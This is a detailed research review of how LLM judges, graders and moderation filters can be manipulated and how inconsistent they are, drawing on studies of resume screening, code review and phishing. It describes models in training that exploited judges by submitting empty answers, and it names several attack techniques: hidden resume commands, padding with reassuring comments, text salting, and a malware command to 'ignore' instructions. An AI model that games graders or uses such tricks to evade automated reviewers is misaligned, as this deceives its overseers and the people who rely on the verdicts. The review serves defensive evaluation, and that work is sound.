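| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, retrained by Zhao and colleagues | 0.1% | 2.9% |

Acceptance of empty responses varied greatly with the type of question. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted 0.7% of them on one general set, but more than 25% on each of the two hardest maths sets.

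Showing the judge only the response and the correct answer, without the question, helped on some tasks. Qwen 2.5 72B's acceptance rate on school arithmetic fell from 87.6% to zero, but on general reasoning questions it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%. For many general questions, the judge also needs the question text to grade the response fairly.

Retraining was the most successful fix. Zhao and colleagues trained a model on 160,000 ordinary grading examples plus 20,000 opening sentences from model-written solutions, which they labelled as wrong. None of the ten test responses was among the added sentences. The retrained model still agreed closely with human graders on ordinary answers. Most of the improvement seems to have come from the ordinary examples, because a model of the same size trained without the added sentences accepted only 1.1% of the empty responses.

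Having the judge reason first and take a majority vote over five attempts did not reliably lower the acceptance rate. The average rate fell from 66.8% to 50.9% for Qwen 2.5 72B but rose from 12.6% to 40.4% for the 7B model.

A retest suggests that some newer judges are better at rejecting empty answers. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tested 14 empty or meaningless responses on seven open judges, using 471 maths problems. The newest judge, a Qwen model released in 2026, accepted essentially only one of the 14. xVerify, a specialised grader, accepted each one on at most 0.4% of problems. The retest included no closed commercial models, so it does not show whether the current successors to GPT-4o and Claude 4 still accept such responses.

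A grader's accuracy on ordinary answers did not reliably predict whether it would reject empty ones. One specialised grader was 97.9% accurate on ordinary answers but accepted a single punctuation mark as correct on 63% of problems. The model it was built from was less accurate, at 93.3%, but accepted the same mark on only 13%.

The set-up around the model also matters. Qwen 2.5 7B accepted one stock phrase on 86% of problems in Lyu and colleagues' test, but on no more than 24% in any of Zhao and colleagues' question sets. The two groups used different problems and apparently different prompts. An operator would need to test its chosen model and prompt together, which it can easily do by submitting some blank answers.

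A weakness also does more harm if submitters are likely to find it. Lyu and colleagues measure this as

exposure = (how often submitters try the trick) × (how often the judge accepts it)

Suppose a judge accepts one trick 90% of the time, but only 1 submitter in 1,000 tries it. Another trick works 60% of the time, and 20 in 1,000 try it. The first produces 0.9 false passes per 1,000 submissions and the second produces 12. The submitters in the experiment were models in training, and they exploited the judge in 12 of the main training runs. The trick with the highest exposure came first in all 12 of those runs, while the trick the judge accepted most often came first in only six. Human submitters can also read about a trick online, so its exposure could rise quickly after someone publishes it.

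The models in training exploited their judges only on hard problems, where honest attempts rarely earned a reward. This fits the economic theory, since people gain the most from a trick when their honest work would fail. But a person would immediately notice a blank answer, so the danger is mostly in systems where nobody reads what the judge accepts.

### Where advocacy ends and manipulation begins

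In the maths experiments, any gain from wording was undeserved. For most real submissions, it is harder to tell whether a gain is deserved, because clear writing and relevant credentials are good reasons for a better verdict. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), two advocates argue hard legal questions before a model judge. The advocates are supposed to persuade, and the questions have no agreed right answer, so a changed verdict does not by itself show that anything went wrong.

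To test whether a submission's wording affected the verdict, someone can rewrite it neutrally, keeping every relevant fact and making it equally clear but leaving out praise, pressure and padding. The judge then assesses both versions several times. If the original consistently does better, its wording improved the verdict.

The test can't detect lies, because a false explanation in a calm tone is already neutral and would pass unchanged. It is therefore also necessary to check whether the facts are true.

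A neutral version of a resume would still say that the candidate led a team of four and holds a network security certificate, so any credit for these facts is legitimate if they are true. It would leave out the sentence of general praise that Baxi and colleagues added to resumes, so by this test the places that DeepSeek awarded for that sentence were a gain from manipulation. A neutral version would also include an invented certificate, but that claim would fail the check on facts.

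Suppose the tea seller appeals the removal of a listing. The seller says that the health claim is gone, that the marketplace restored a similar listing last month, and that the family depends on the income. The first point is relevant and easy to check. The second is the consistency technique from Hwang and colleagues' experiment, but it is also an ordinary argument from precedent. If the earlier case exists and is similar, the neutral version should keep that argument.

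Whether the neutral version should include the family's income depends on the marketplace's rules. Income is irrelevant to whether the listing makes a health claim, but it might matter if the rules allow hardship to shorten a suspension. Because a sentence that is evidence in one decision can merely add pressure in another, the person rewriting has to know what the judge is deciding.

Essays are the hardest case because the teacher may be grading partly on wording, and a neutral rewrite would remove some of the skill that a mark for style should reward. The test still works for separate marks on accuracy or use of evidence, which should stay the same when the prose becomes plainer. If an essay cites a book, the neutral version keeps the citation, and someone has to check that the book exists and supports the claim.

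The neutral version may also score higher than the original, which could show that the judge penalises honest caution. A student who writes "the evidence suggests" instead of "this proves" could lose marks this way without having manipulated anything.

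## Different verdicts on equivalent cases

Comparing a submission with a neutral rewrite only works if the judge would give the same text the same verdict twice. Two studies suggest very different levels of stability in model judges. In *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, Biskupski and Kleber (2026) selected 12 capable judges from 37 models and had each one judge 534 items five times under each of three prompts. For every combination of model and prompt, the repeated verdicts agreed at least 95.54% of the time.

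In *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested the same attack in the submission under different operator prompts. On one model, the attack succeeded 6.67% of the time under one prompt and 73.33% under another.

These results do not conflict, because a judge can be steady when nothing changes and still react strongly to a small change. Inconsistency can take five forms:

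- The same text gets different verdicts on different occasions.
- Rewording changes the verdict although the meaning is the same.
- Swapping the order of two submissions changes which one wins.
- A different prompt or model changes the verdict.
- The stated reason contradicts the verdict or the treatment of an earlier case.

Inconsistency is different from error, since a marketplace that blocks the same honest tea listing every day is consistent but wrong. Unlike error, inconsistency can be measured without knowing the right verdict, by comparing verdicts with each other.

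### The same text judged twice

A model's *temperature* setting controls how much randomness goes into choosing each token. At temperature 0, the model should always choose the most probable token and so give the same answer every time.

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare two answers to each of 29 questions, 50 times per question, at temperature 1. The *flip rate* is the share of trials that differ from the most common verdict:

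flip rate = 1 − (count of the most common verdict) / (number of trials)

If a judge prefers answer A 40 times, prefers B 8 times and calls 2 ties, the flip rate is 20%. The flip rate averaged 13.6% across both judges, but for the median question it was only 4% with one judge and 6% with the other. Most of the instability came from a few questions, including one with a flip rate of 56%. Yagubyan chose answers of similar quality, so ordinary submissions would probably produce fewer flips.

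At temperature 0, the flip rates fell to 2.8% for one judge and 7.9% for the other. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) tested four newer judges on one cloud platform, also at temperature 0, and found flip rates between 0.13% and 9.7% over ten runs, depending on the judge and the test. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the steadiest.

Gemini 2.5 Pro had a flip rate of 4.9% across 5,000 comparisons. Among the comparisons where its verdict changed at least once, the rate was about 40%, so roughly 12% of the comparisons accounted for all the changes. Ayyagari suspects the verdicts change because the way servers group requests affects rounding in the model's calculations, but did not test this.

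The changes mostly cancelled out when Ayyagari combined the verdicts to rank ten chatbots. With Gemini as the judge, no chatbot went from beating the reference model to losing to it. A job applicant doesn't benefit from this averaging, because the employer acts on a single verdict.

Studies differ on how much a lower temperature makes verdicts more consistent. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) cites earlier tests in which judges repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 but as little as 70% at temperature 1. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), a score for instability within pairs of answers hardly changed between temperatures 0.1 and 0.9. On the harder questions, it stayed between 0.405 and 0.415 for the larger of two Qwen models. Random choice of tokens therefore explains little of that instability.

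### The same text on a later day

An operator may also update the model between two submissions. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) repeatedly sent the same versions of 3,121 Wikipedia pages to OpenAI and DeepSeek systems between July and September 2025. They counted a page as inconsistent if a system refused it on one date and accepted it on another.

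| System | Inconsistent pages | Average refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 173 (5.55%) | 3.9% |
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | 92 (2.95%) | 2.4% |
| GPT-5 | 62 (1.99%) | 1.2% |
| DeepSeek, English text | 7 (0.22%) | 2.5% |
| DeepSeek, Chinese text | 3 (0.10%) | 2.7% |

DeepSeek refused more pages than GPT-5 but nearly always refused the same ones. The audit can measure inconsistency but not error, because it has no list of pages that a system should refuse.

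Only the moderation endpoint, a service that labels text as harmful or acceptable, judged the pages directly. The researchers asked the chat models to repeat each page and counted any failure to repeat it as a refusal. Such refusals are weaker evidence of how those models would moderate a post. The endpoint's figure is puzzling because Dai and colleagues say the endpoint does not change between public updates. The figure may include results from an older version that they also recorded.

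Checking each page once per date makes it hard to tell a policy change from chance. After GPT-4.1 began refusing pages about abortion in September, Dai and colleagues tested several pages 100 times each. The model always refused a page on the history of abortion and never refused an unrelated page on skilled workers. It refused a page on anti-abortion movements 75 of the 100 times, although it had not refused that page in the regular monitoring. A submitter whose text is refused only some of the time could get it accepted by sending it again.

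### What repeated attempts are worth

As in the earlier example, a bad listing with an independent 10% chance of passing on each attempt has a 65% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. For n attempts with probability p each, the chance is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, so 22 attempts at 10% each would raise it to 90%. But an average pass rate of 10% doesn't mean that every bad listing has a 10% chance each time. The next table shows three imaginary marketplaces that all pass 10% of bad listings on the first attempt.

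| How the 10% arises | Pass within one attempt | Pass within ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Every bad listing has a 10% chance each time | 10% | 65% |
| One in five has a 50% chance each time, the rest have none | 10% | 20% |
| One in ten always passes, the rest never do | 10% | 10% |

Yagubyan's and Ayyagari's results look most like the second marketplace, since most verdicts were stable and a minority were close to 50/50. Resubmitting there helps only sellers with borderline listings. A seller who fails five times in a row can be fairly sure the listing isn't borderline.

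An operator can reduce the gain from resubmitting by judging each listing several times and taking a majority vote. Yagubyan found that 11 trials were enough, on average, for the majority to match the 50-trial verdict with 95% probability. If a bad listing has a 10% chance of passing each trial, it has about a 0.03% chance of passing at least six of 11 independent trials. Voting does not correct a judge that usually gets a case wrong, since a bad listing with a 60% chance of passing each trial passes the vote about 75% of the time.

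The system can instead store its first verdict and return it whenever identical text arrives, which takes less computation than voting. Both methods deal with repeated submissions of the same text, but the seller can still change the text.

### Why zero randomness does not stop rewording

If temperature 0 worked perfectly, the same wording would always get the same verdict, and a seller would gain nothing by resubmitting a blocked listing unchanged. But the verdict could still vary with the wording. If the judge wrongly passed one in ten of the possible rewordings, a seller who tried ten unrelated ones would have a 65% chance of getting at least one through.

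An adaptive attacker can do better than choosing at random, as the twelve rounds of rewriting in EvoHarmBench showed. A perfectly repeatable judge would also make a successful wording more valuable, because the seller could use it for every new listing, or sell it to other sellers, until the marketplace changed its model or prompt. If the verdicts were random, a wording that passed once at a 10% chance would probably fail the next time.

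In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) audited AutoMod, a machine-learning tool that screens live chat on the streaming site Twitch. They found that it gave repeatable results but was easy to evade. They do not describe AutoMod as a language model, so its error rates may not apply to language models used as judges.

Researchers sent 100 hateful messages to a private test channel, and AutoMod blocked 35. When they sent the same messages again among 100 harmless ones, it blocked the same 35. Changing the order of the messages made no difference. They then tested six kinds of small alteration on 50 offensive expressions. AutoMod detected all the unaltered expressions but only 4% of those altered in some of these ways, although it still caught most alterations of certain common slurs.

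Apart from its tests of repeated and altered messages, the audit mainly measures AutoMod's errors by comparing its decisions with the labels in existing hate speech datasets. AutoMod caught 22% of hateful messages at its strictest setting. Even at a more lenient setting, it blocked 89.5% of harmless messages that used sensitive words in an educational or empowering way. Someone whose harmless message was blocked would probably gain nothing by sending it again.

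### Swapping the order

The order of two submissions may affect a judge that compares them. In a pilot test, Ayyagari had judges compare the same two chatbots' answers in both orders. One judge's flip rate across repeated runs was 2.86% in one order and 2.89% in the other, and the same chatbot won overall in both. Swapping the order therefore barely changed how consistent the judge was across runs, but these figures don't measure how many individual verdicts changed with the order. The two chatbots also differed clearly in ability, which leaves less room for order to matter.

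Yagubyan reports that GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions, but this is hard to interpret because he randomised the order of the answers between trials. If "A" in his results always means the same answer regardless of order, the judge may have preferred that answer rather than its position. If "A" means whichever answer came first, a judge that consistently preferred one answer would appear to change its verdict in about half the trials, and the 13.6% average would not measure repeatability.

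Submitters can exploit the order in which a model reads submissions only if they can influence it, for instance when an employer lists applications by time of arrival. The employer can guard against this by having the model compare each pair of applications in both orders and counting a win only if the same application wins both times.

### A different prompt or a different judge

Li and colleagues tested three prompt templates on four small open models, using translation tasks. The table shows the success rate of one prompt injection attack, in percent.

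| Judge | Plain template | Arena-Hard template | Google Vertex template |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenChat 3.5 | 12.9 | 3.3 | 7.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5.0 | 39.2 | 27.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 37.5 | 96.3 | 49.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.7 | 0.0 | 73.3 |

No template was safest for every model. The Arena-Hard template stopped the attack completely on Llama but let it succeed nearly every time on Mistral. An operator who replaces the model and keeps the old prompt could therefore make the system much easier to manipulate.

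Li and colleagues also tried to make a safer template by repeatedly revising one against this attack on OpenChat. Averaged over three attacks, the new template had the lowest attack success rate on Mistral and Qwen and tied for the lowest on Llama. On OpenChat, its average was 6.1%, compared with 2.1% for Arena-Hard and 3.1% for Google Vertex. The paper's text claims an improvement on OpenChat and gives the Arena-Hard and Google Vertex averages as 20.08% and 23.06%, but its own table contradicts this.

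Changing the prompt can also affect verdicts on honest submissions. Yagubyan reworded a prompt without changing its meaning and tried both versions on ten questions with two judges. The majority verdict changed in 5 of the 20 cases. With so few cases and only 20 trials for each, some of these changes may have been due to chance on close questions.

Changing the judge had a similar effect. Yagubyan's two judges agreed on 76% of the questions. Ayyagari listed 15 pairs of chatbots with an expected winner in each, based mostly on product tier, generation and public rankings. The expected chatbot won every run of the Gemini judge in 12 pairs, but it won under every judge in only eight. Judging with a second model can therefore reveal disagreement that repeated runs of one model would not.

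In content moderation, this disagreement can determine whose speech a platform removes. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested eight systems on 300 social media posts, each containing one of three slurs. Members of the communities these slurs target had labelled each use as either derogatory or reclaimed (for example, to express pride or friendship).

The audit mainly measures error. It uses Cohen's κ, which is 0 when two sets of labels agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they agree completely. Across all three slurs, each system's κ against the community labels was between −0.10 and 0.30. The audit also measures inconsistency between systems, whose verdicts on the same posts differed widely. WildGuard, one of the four systems built for moderation, flagged every reclaimed post.

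Chance and Chang conclude that whether a post stays up depends less on a platform's stated policy than on which vendor the platform uses. The comparison may exaggerate some of the differences, because the systems give different kinds of output. For example, WildGuard was designed to check requests to chatbots, and the researchers counted its "harmful request" label as a verdict of derogatory use.

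They also tested adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt. This improved results for GPT-4o and Gemma 2 but worsened them for Llama 3. ShieldGemma's results improved after the researchers added a sentence saying that reclaimed language was allowed, but its estimated probability of a violation fell for both kinds of post, by 0.13 for reclaimed use and 0.06 for derogatory use. It had mostly become more lenient, which helped because it had been flagging too many reclaimed posts.

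A submitter can exploit differences between judges by choosing where to submit. Suppose two marketplaces each wrongly pass 20% of bad listings, and their judges disagree on 24% of bad listings, the same rate as Yagubyan's pair. Then 8% of bad listings pass at both marketplaces, 12% only at the first and 12% only at the second, so a seller who tries both has a 32% chance of getting a bad listing accepted by at least one. Within a single marketplace, posting under a different product category may have the same effect if it changes the policy text in the judge's prompt.

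### Reasons that contradict the verdict or an earlier case

Biskupski and Kleber examined explanations from three of their judges. Up to 98% of the explanations from GPT-4o and the reasoning model QwQ were high quality, compared with 80% to 86% of those from the smaller Qwen 2.5 7B. Qwen's explanations often failed to match its verdicts or were too general. Biskupski and Kleber didn't count these two faults separately, so they give no rate of outright contradictions.

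The reason a model gives for a refusal can also contradict how it treated earlier cases. In Dai and colleagues' audit, GPT-4.1 cited length in 69.8% of its refusals. It gave length as one reason for refusing to repeat a page on the persecution of Uyghurs in China, but it had repeated more than 380 longer pages. An honest seller given such a reason might shorten a listing even though its length wasn't the problem.

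An explanation that uses the policy's language isn't good evidence that the policy determined the verdict. When Chance and Chang added their definitions to the prompt, words from the definition of reclaimed use also appeared in explanations for verdicts of derogatory use. Explanations from different models were very similar even where the verdicts differed, but this is weaker evidence because the similarity measure tends to give high scores to any two texts on the same subject.

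Inconsistent verdicts give a submitter real precedents to cite. The tea seller can save the one approval among several rejections and mention it in the next appeal. In Hwang and colleagues' experiment, even an unsupported claim of earlier approval usually raised scores slightly. A model cannot tell a real precedent from an invented one unless it has access to the marketplace's records.

### Contesting a correct verdict

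An appeal gives the submitter another attempt, and usually only those who lost will use it. Suppose a judge wrongly passes 10 of 100 bad listings, and a second, equally accurate judge hears appeals from the other 90 sellers. The second judge wrongly passes nine more, so 19 bad listings are now on sale. Appeals also help honest sellers. If the first judge wrongly blocks 5 of 100 acceptable listings and the second restores four, only one of them stays blocked.

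This calculation assumes that the second judge is as accurate as the first, but a model that reviews its own verdict may do worse, which makes self-review a poor safeguard. Biskupski and Kleber gave six models their own earlier verdicts and explanations and asked them to correct any errors. The models' F1 scores, which combine precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, fell for nearly every combination of model and prompt. The average drop was only 0.01 for GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, but larger for the smallest models.

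That experiment does not show whether a model changes its verdict when a submitter objects, because nobody disputed the verdicts. A test of this would start with correct verdicts and have the submitter insist, without new evidence, that the judge was wrong. It would also need a control group in which the judge reviews the same cases again without an objection, since some verdicts change anyway. If 8% changed after an objection and 5% without one, the objection would account for 3 percentage points.

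The test should also include wrong verdicts and objections backed by evidence. A judge that never changed its verdict would resist every dishonest appeal, but it would also reject an appeal from the tea seller who had removed the health claim and could prove it.

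## Measurements of manipulation in live systems

In most experiments so far, researchers or their software wrote the manipulated text. To find out what real submitters do, researchers have to search submissions to live systems. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, searched 196,682 resumes from hireEZ, a recruitment platform.

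A hireEZ product that matches applicants to jobs supplied 83,277 of the resumes, from July 2024 to November 2025. The other 113,405, from July 2019 to December 2025, came from applicant tracking systems, the databases where employers keep applications.

Zhang and colleagues looked only for hidden text, so their count leaves out visible praise, like the sentences in Baxi and colleagues' experiment, and visible lies.

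### Two detectors and a check by hand

Zhang and colleagues built two detectors. The first, the Hybrid Cascade Detector, searches the PDF for text that is tiny, almost the same colour as its background or nearly absent from the rendered page. About 2% of resumes contain such text. GPT-5 then reads only those passages and decides whether each is a deliberate manipulation or an accident, such as a watermark left by conversion software.

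The second, the Visual Discrepancy Analyzer, gives GPT-5 images of the pages and the extracted text, and asks which parts of the text a reader of the images could not see. It takes about 25 seconds and costs 1.3 cents per resume, compared with 1.35 seconds and 0.01 cents for the first. It timed out on some very long resumes.

Both detectors gave a result for 62,029 of the recent resumes. The researchers then checked samples by hand.

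| Flagged by | Resumes | Checked by hand | Found to be manipulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both detectors | 517 | 100 | 100 |
| Cascade detector only | 276 | 100 | 60 |
| Visual detector only | 85 | 85 | 41 |
| Neither | 61,151 | 100 | 0 |

The cascade detector's mistakes mostly involved decorative text and odd headers. The visual detector sometimes flagged plainly visible text as hidden. With the hand checks weighted by group size, precision was 86.1% for the cascade detector and 92.7% for the visual one.

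Zhang and colleagues ran the cheaper cascade detector on the full collection. It flagged 2,030 resumes, or about 1%. The rate was 1.19% for the job-matching product and 0.91% for the tracking systems.

They go too far in calling these rates conservative lower bounds, because at 86.1% precision only about 1,750 of the 2,030 would be real manipulations, or 0.9% of all resumes. The hand checks also covered only recent resumes, so the detector's precision on resumes from 2019 is unknown.

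The true rate could be higher than 1%, because both detectors may have missed cases. The clean sample of 100 is too small to rule this out. If 3% of the 61,151 unflagged resumes were manipulated, a random sample of 100 would still contain none about 5% of the time. The sample is therefore consistent with as many as 1,800 missed cases, more than twice the number the detectors found in this group.

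### Why catching 87% can be useless

Manipulated resumes are rare, so even a detector with a low false positive rate can flag more honest resumes than manipulated ones. Zhang and colleagues showed this by testing three general-purpose prompt-injection detectors, which read only the text, on 10,000 resumes, 100 of which were confirmed to be manipulated. The number of honest resumes each detector flagged can be calculated from the published precision and recall.

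| Detector | Manipulated resumes caught, of 100 | Honest resumes flagged, of 9,900 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| DataSentinel | 87 | About 9,500 | 0.9% |
| PromptArmor | 7 | 5 | 58.3% |
| PromptGuard | 5 | 6 | 45.5% |

DataSentinel had the highest recall of the three detectors, catching 87% of the manipulated resumes, but it flagged more than 90% of all resumes. About 1% of all resumes were manipulated, and a resume that DataSentinel flagged was slightly less likely to be manipulated than one picked at random.

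The general rule uses the share of submissions that are manipulated (p), the detector's recall (r) and its false positive rate (f):

precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

A hypothetical detector might catch 87% of manipulated resumes and wrongly flag 5% of honest ones. Among 10,000 resumes, 100 of them manipulated, it would flag 87 correctly and 495 wrongly, for a precision of 15%. If 1,000 were manipulated, it would flag 870 correctly and 450 wrongly, for a precision of 66%. A vendor's precision figure is therefore of little use to an employer whose applicants manipulate their resumes more or less often than those in the vendor's test.

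If 1% of resumes are manipulated, this detector could wrongly flag only about 10 of every 9,900 honest ones for 90% of its flags to be right. Zhang and colleagues' cascade detector came fairly close. It wrongly flagged about 110 of some 61,300 honest resumes (0.18%), but those errors still made up 14% of its flags.

PromptArmor and PromptGuard failed in the opposite way, because they are designed to detect commands and most hidden text in resumes contains none. If the 100 manipulated resumes had the same mix as the recent data, only nine or ten contained a command, and the detectors may have caught most of those. PromptArmor had the same weakness in Vo and colleagues' experiment.

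The test cannot measure the recall of Zhang and colleagues' own detectors, because the 100 manipulated resumes in it were ones that both detectors had already caught.

### An older trick than language models

In the job-matching product, 90.5% of the flagged resumes contained data injection, meaning hidden information but no command to the model. The share was 95.7% in the tracking systems. Applicants most often hid lists of skills. Others hid invented experience, a certificate or requirements copied from the job advertisement.

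By these percentages, only about 140 resumes, or roughly one in 1,400, contained a hidden command. About 60% of the commands combined several techniques, and most of the rest were plain requests. Zhang and colleagues found none of the optimised text that researchers generate by automated search. Their detector might have missed some, since GPT-5 could misclassify a meaningless string as a conversion error.

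Applicants were hiding keywords well before employers used language models. In the tracking systems, the cascade detector flagged between 0.6% and 0.8% of resumes in every half-year from late 2019 to late 2023. Fortune (2024) described keywords in tiny white letters as a trick that had been around for years and was making a comeback. Dodds (2025) explains in *Can AI ‘prompt-injections’ actually help you land a job interview?* that older tracking systems often relied on crude keyword searches, and that applicants hid phrases such as "leadership skills" to match them.

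Much of what Zhang and colleagues count as prompt injection may therefore have been aimed at a keyword search. The hidden skills can still affect a model judge, because they reach the prompt whatever the applicant intended. But the 1% figure is poor evidence that 1% of applicants tried to deceive a language model.

The rate in the tracking systems rose to about 1.2% in both halves of 2024, then fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025, back within its earlier range. In the job-matching product, the rate fell from about 1.5% in mid-2024 to about 1.0% in late 2025, but the estimated number of manipulated resumes kept growing because more people applied. The paper's abstract says that prevalence "has increased noticeably" over the past one to two years, which describes 2024 well but not the end of 2025.

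Zhang and colleagues suggest that publicity about prompt injection caused the rise and that fear of being caught caused the decline. The renewed use of white-font keywords would explain the rise at least as well, since so few of the flagged resumes contain commands. The rate could also have shifted if the data came from different employers' systems over time.

A New York Times report, reprinted in The Star as *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it* (2025), says that commands to chatbots rose sharply in 2025, but hireEZ's overall rates were falling that year. Commands may have become more common while hidden text as a whole became less common, since commands made up 9.5% of the flagged resumes in the recent collection and 4.3% in the longer one.

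Other companies' estimates vary widely. Greenhouse, a hiring platform, told the Times that 1% of the resumes it reviewed in the first half of 2025 contained a trick. ManpowerGroup, a staffing firm, estimated that about 10% of the resumes it scans with AI, or 100,000 a year, contain hidden text. Max Leaming of ManpowerGroup told Dodds that the share of all the company's resumes with hidden text was probably in single digits.

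ManpowerGroup counts hidden text of any kind, but this alone does not seem to explain the gap, because only about 2% of hireEZ's resumes contained any text that looked hidden. Leaming also pointed out that recruiters and application services may add the text. Some applicants may not know it is there.

None of these figures measures how many people got a job with a manipulated resume. The hireEZ data contained no hiring decisions, and Zhang and colleagues chose not to test such resumes on live systems because doing so might have harmed real applicants.

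The evidence of success is anecdotal. One graduate told the Times that she got one interview from about 60 applications, then six from about 30 more after she added hidden commands. But the second group of applications went to different jobs at a different time, and people who got nothing from the trick have less reason to talk to a reporter. Leaming and the recruiting consultant Mike Peditto told Dodds that hidden prompts rarely get past modern systems, though ManpowerGroup has an obvious interest in discouraging them.

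### Scripts that vouch for themselves

Cloudflare lets customers run small programs, called Workers, on its network and uses language models to help find abusive ones. Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) describes scripts its researchers found in March 2026 that contained text meant to mislead those models. In one, found during a surge in scripts that set up VPN and proxy connections, someone had added thousands of lines of comments in several languages to tell AI reviewers that the code was safe. Comments have no effect on what a program does. Cloudflare does not say how many such scripts it found or whether any passed review.

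Cloudflare's researchers then tested whether such comments work. They took 100 scripts that the company's blocking rules had already confirmed as malicious or abusive, about half of them for phishing and a third for proxies. They scattered between 1 and 1,000 reassuring comments through each script, in five languages, and asked seven models for a verdict. Four were cheap, fast models and three were flagships, but Cloudflare does not name them.

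The most vulnerable of the cheap models detected 90% of the original scripts but 67% of the versions with 20 comments. Adding many more comments often raised detection again. At 1,000 comments, some models returned towards their original rates, and a second cheap model detected 91%. A third stayed below its original rate at every volume. Cloudflare thinks that most models eventually treated the repeated claims of safety as a sign of fraud.

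A higher price did not guarantee better detection. Small numbers of added comments had little effect on one flagship model, but its detection rate without them was 67%, no better than the vulnerable cheap model's rate with 20 comments added.

Some of the recovery may be due to how Cloudflare counted answers. It left malformed answers out of its analysis of comment density, and at 1,000 comments two of the flagship models sometimes returned garbled text or refused to answer. If a platform's software lets a script through whenever it gets no usable verdict, the submitter succeeds without having to persuade the model.

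### Few comments, or large files?

Cloudflare concludes that comments work best when they make up less than 1% of a script. The table combines Cloudflare's figures with more exact ones for heavily commented scripts from *Cloudflare warns of AI code review prompt injection* (Mitchell, 2026).

| Scripts | Average detection rate |
|---|---|
| Original scripts, without added comments | 67.3% |
| Comments under 1% of the file | 53.3% |
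| Comments over 25% of the file | 97.9% |
| Comments over 50% of the file | 98.9% |
| Files under 500 KB | Nearly 100% |
| Files over 3 MB | 12% to 18% |

The last two rows suggest that file size could explain the results in the other rows instead. If 20 comments take up 4 KB, they make up 29% of a script that was 10 KB before they were added, but only about 0.1% of a 3 MB script. The "under 1%" group therefore contains many large files, which the models usually miss anyway, and the "over 25%" group contains mostly small ones, which they usually catch.

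A simplified calculation shows that file size could account for the whole drop. Assume that the models detect every small script and 15% of large ones, and that comments have no effect. If 38% of the original scripts are large, the average detection rate is about 67%. In a group where 55% are large, it is about 53%.

Cloudflare also made a fairer comparison, between scripts of the same size with and without comments. In at least one size group, 20 comments raised detection by 4.9 percentage points. The vulnerable model's fall from 90% to 67% is better evidence that comments can fool a model, since it seems to compare versions of the same 100 scripts. The 1% threshold for the seven models together may reflect only file size.

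The file-size effect is hard to interpret. The models' input limits ranged from 376 KB to 2.8 MB of text, so the researchers had to shorten 47 scripts, including every file over 3 MB. If they cut out the malicious part, no model could have found it. Cloudflare reports that models also missed malicious code that fit within their limits when thousands of lines of ordinary library code surrounded it, but it gives no separate detection rate for this kind of dilution. The distinction matters to operators because they could avoid shortening long scripts by having the model read them in sections, but dilution might persist within each section.

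Cloudflare's request count also doesn't match its description of the experiment. Testing 23 variants of each of 100 scripts on seven models would take 16,100 requests, but Cloudflare reports 18,400. The extra 2,300 is exactly what one more model would need. The researchers may have dropped an eighth model from the results or run one of the seven twice, but Cloudflare doesn't explain the difference.

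All 100 scripts were malicious, so the test, like EvoHarmBench, does not measure false positives. This matters most for the high detection rates in heavily commented files, because honest developers may also write long comments. They may also write comments in Russian, which raised one model's detection rate by 14 points.

### Phishing emails and a malware prototype

Some phishing emails now contain hidden text intended for automated filters. In May 2026, Bertiger and Wescott of the email security company Sublime Security described two examples. One hid the text of a sportswear newsletter, and the other hid a calm story about colleagues editing a guide. The senders apparently hoped that a filter would classify the message as an ordinary newsletter or story. This technique is dilution with hidden text that doesn't include any commands to the filter.

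Sublime's own system caught both emails. Wescott told IT Brew, a trade publication, "We did not see it work," though he thought it could work. He had seen a few dozen distinct cases that week. Commands of the kind that get news coverage made up less than 1% of what the company found.

A month later, *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* (Scholten and Filar, 2026) described a more elaborate email that Sublime also caught. Its extra text imitated technical data from a web browser, and part of it was written in the voice of an AI assistant, as if the model judge had produced it. This resembles the role confusion that Ye and colleagues studied.

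The hidden padding may be much more common than Sublime's few dozen cases suggest. The OECD's *Over One Million Phishing Emails Evade AI Security via Text Salting* (2026), an AI-generated summary in an incident database, reports that the security company Barracuda counted more than a million such emails. Barracuda must have identified the emails to count them, and the summary doesn't include how many reached an inbox, so the evasion claimed in the title is uncertain.

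Researchers cannot tell from the technique alone which kind of filter a sender wanted to fool. Microsoft (2026) searched emails for a set of invisible characters that can conceal commands to a model. An early version of the search also flagged the emoji for the English, Scottish and Welsh flags, which contain the same characters. The improved version found finance-themed phishing that used the characters to get past filters, and the number of matches rose sharply on 9 February 2026. Counting every match as prompt injection would have mistaken this rise in phishing for a rise in prompt injection.

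Malware authors have tried commands as well. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes a program that someone uploaded anonymously in early June 2025 to VirusTotal, a site that scans files for malware. The program contained a command telling an AI model to ignore its instructions and report that it had found no malware. The command failed against two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, when Check Point tested it. The program looked unfinished and printed the data it collected to the screen rather than sending it anywhere, so it may have been an experiment. In online advertising, Unit 42, a threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, reports its first observation of hidden text meant to get an advertisement past an AI reviewer.

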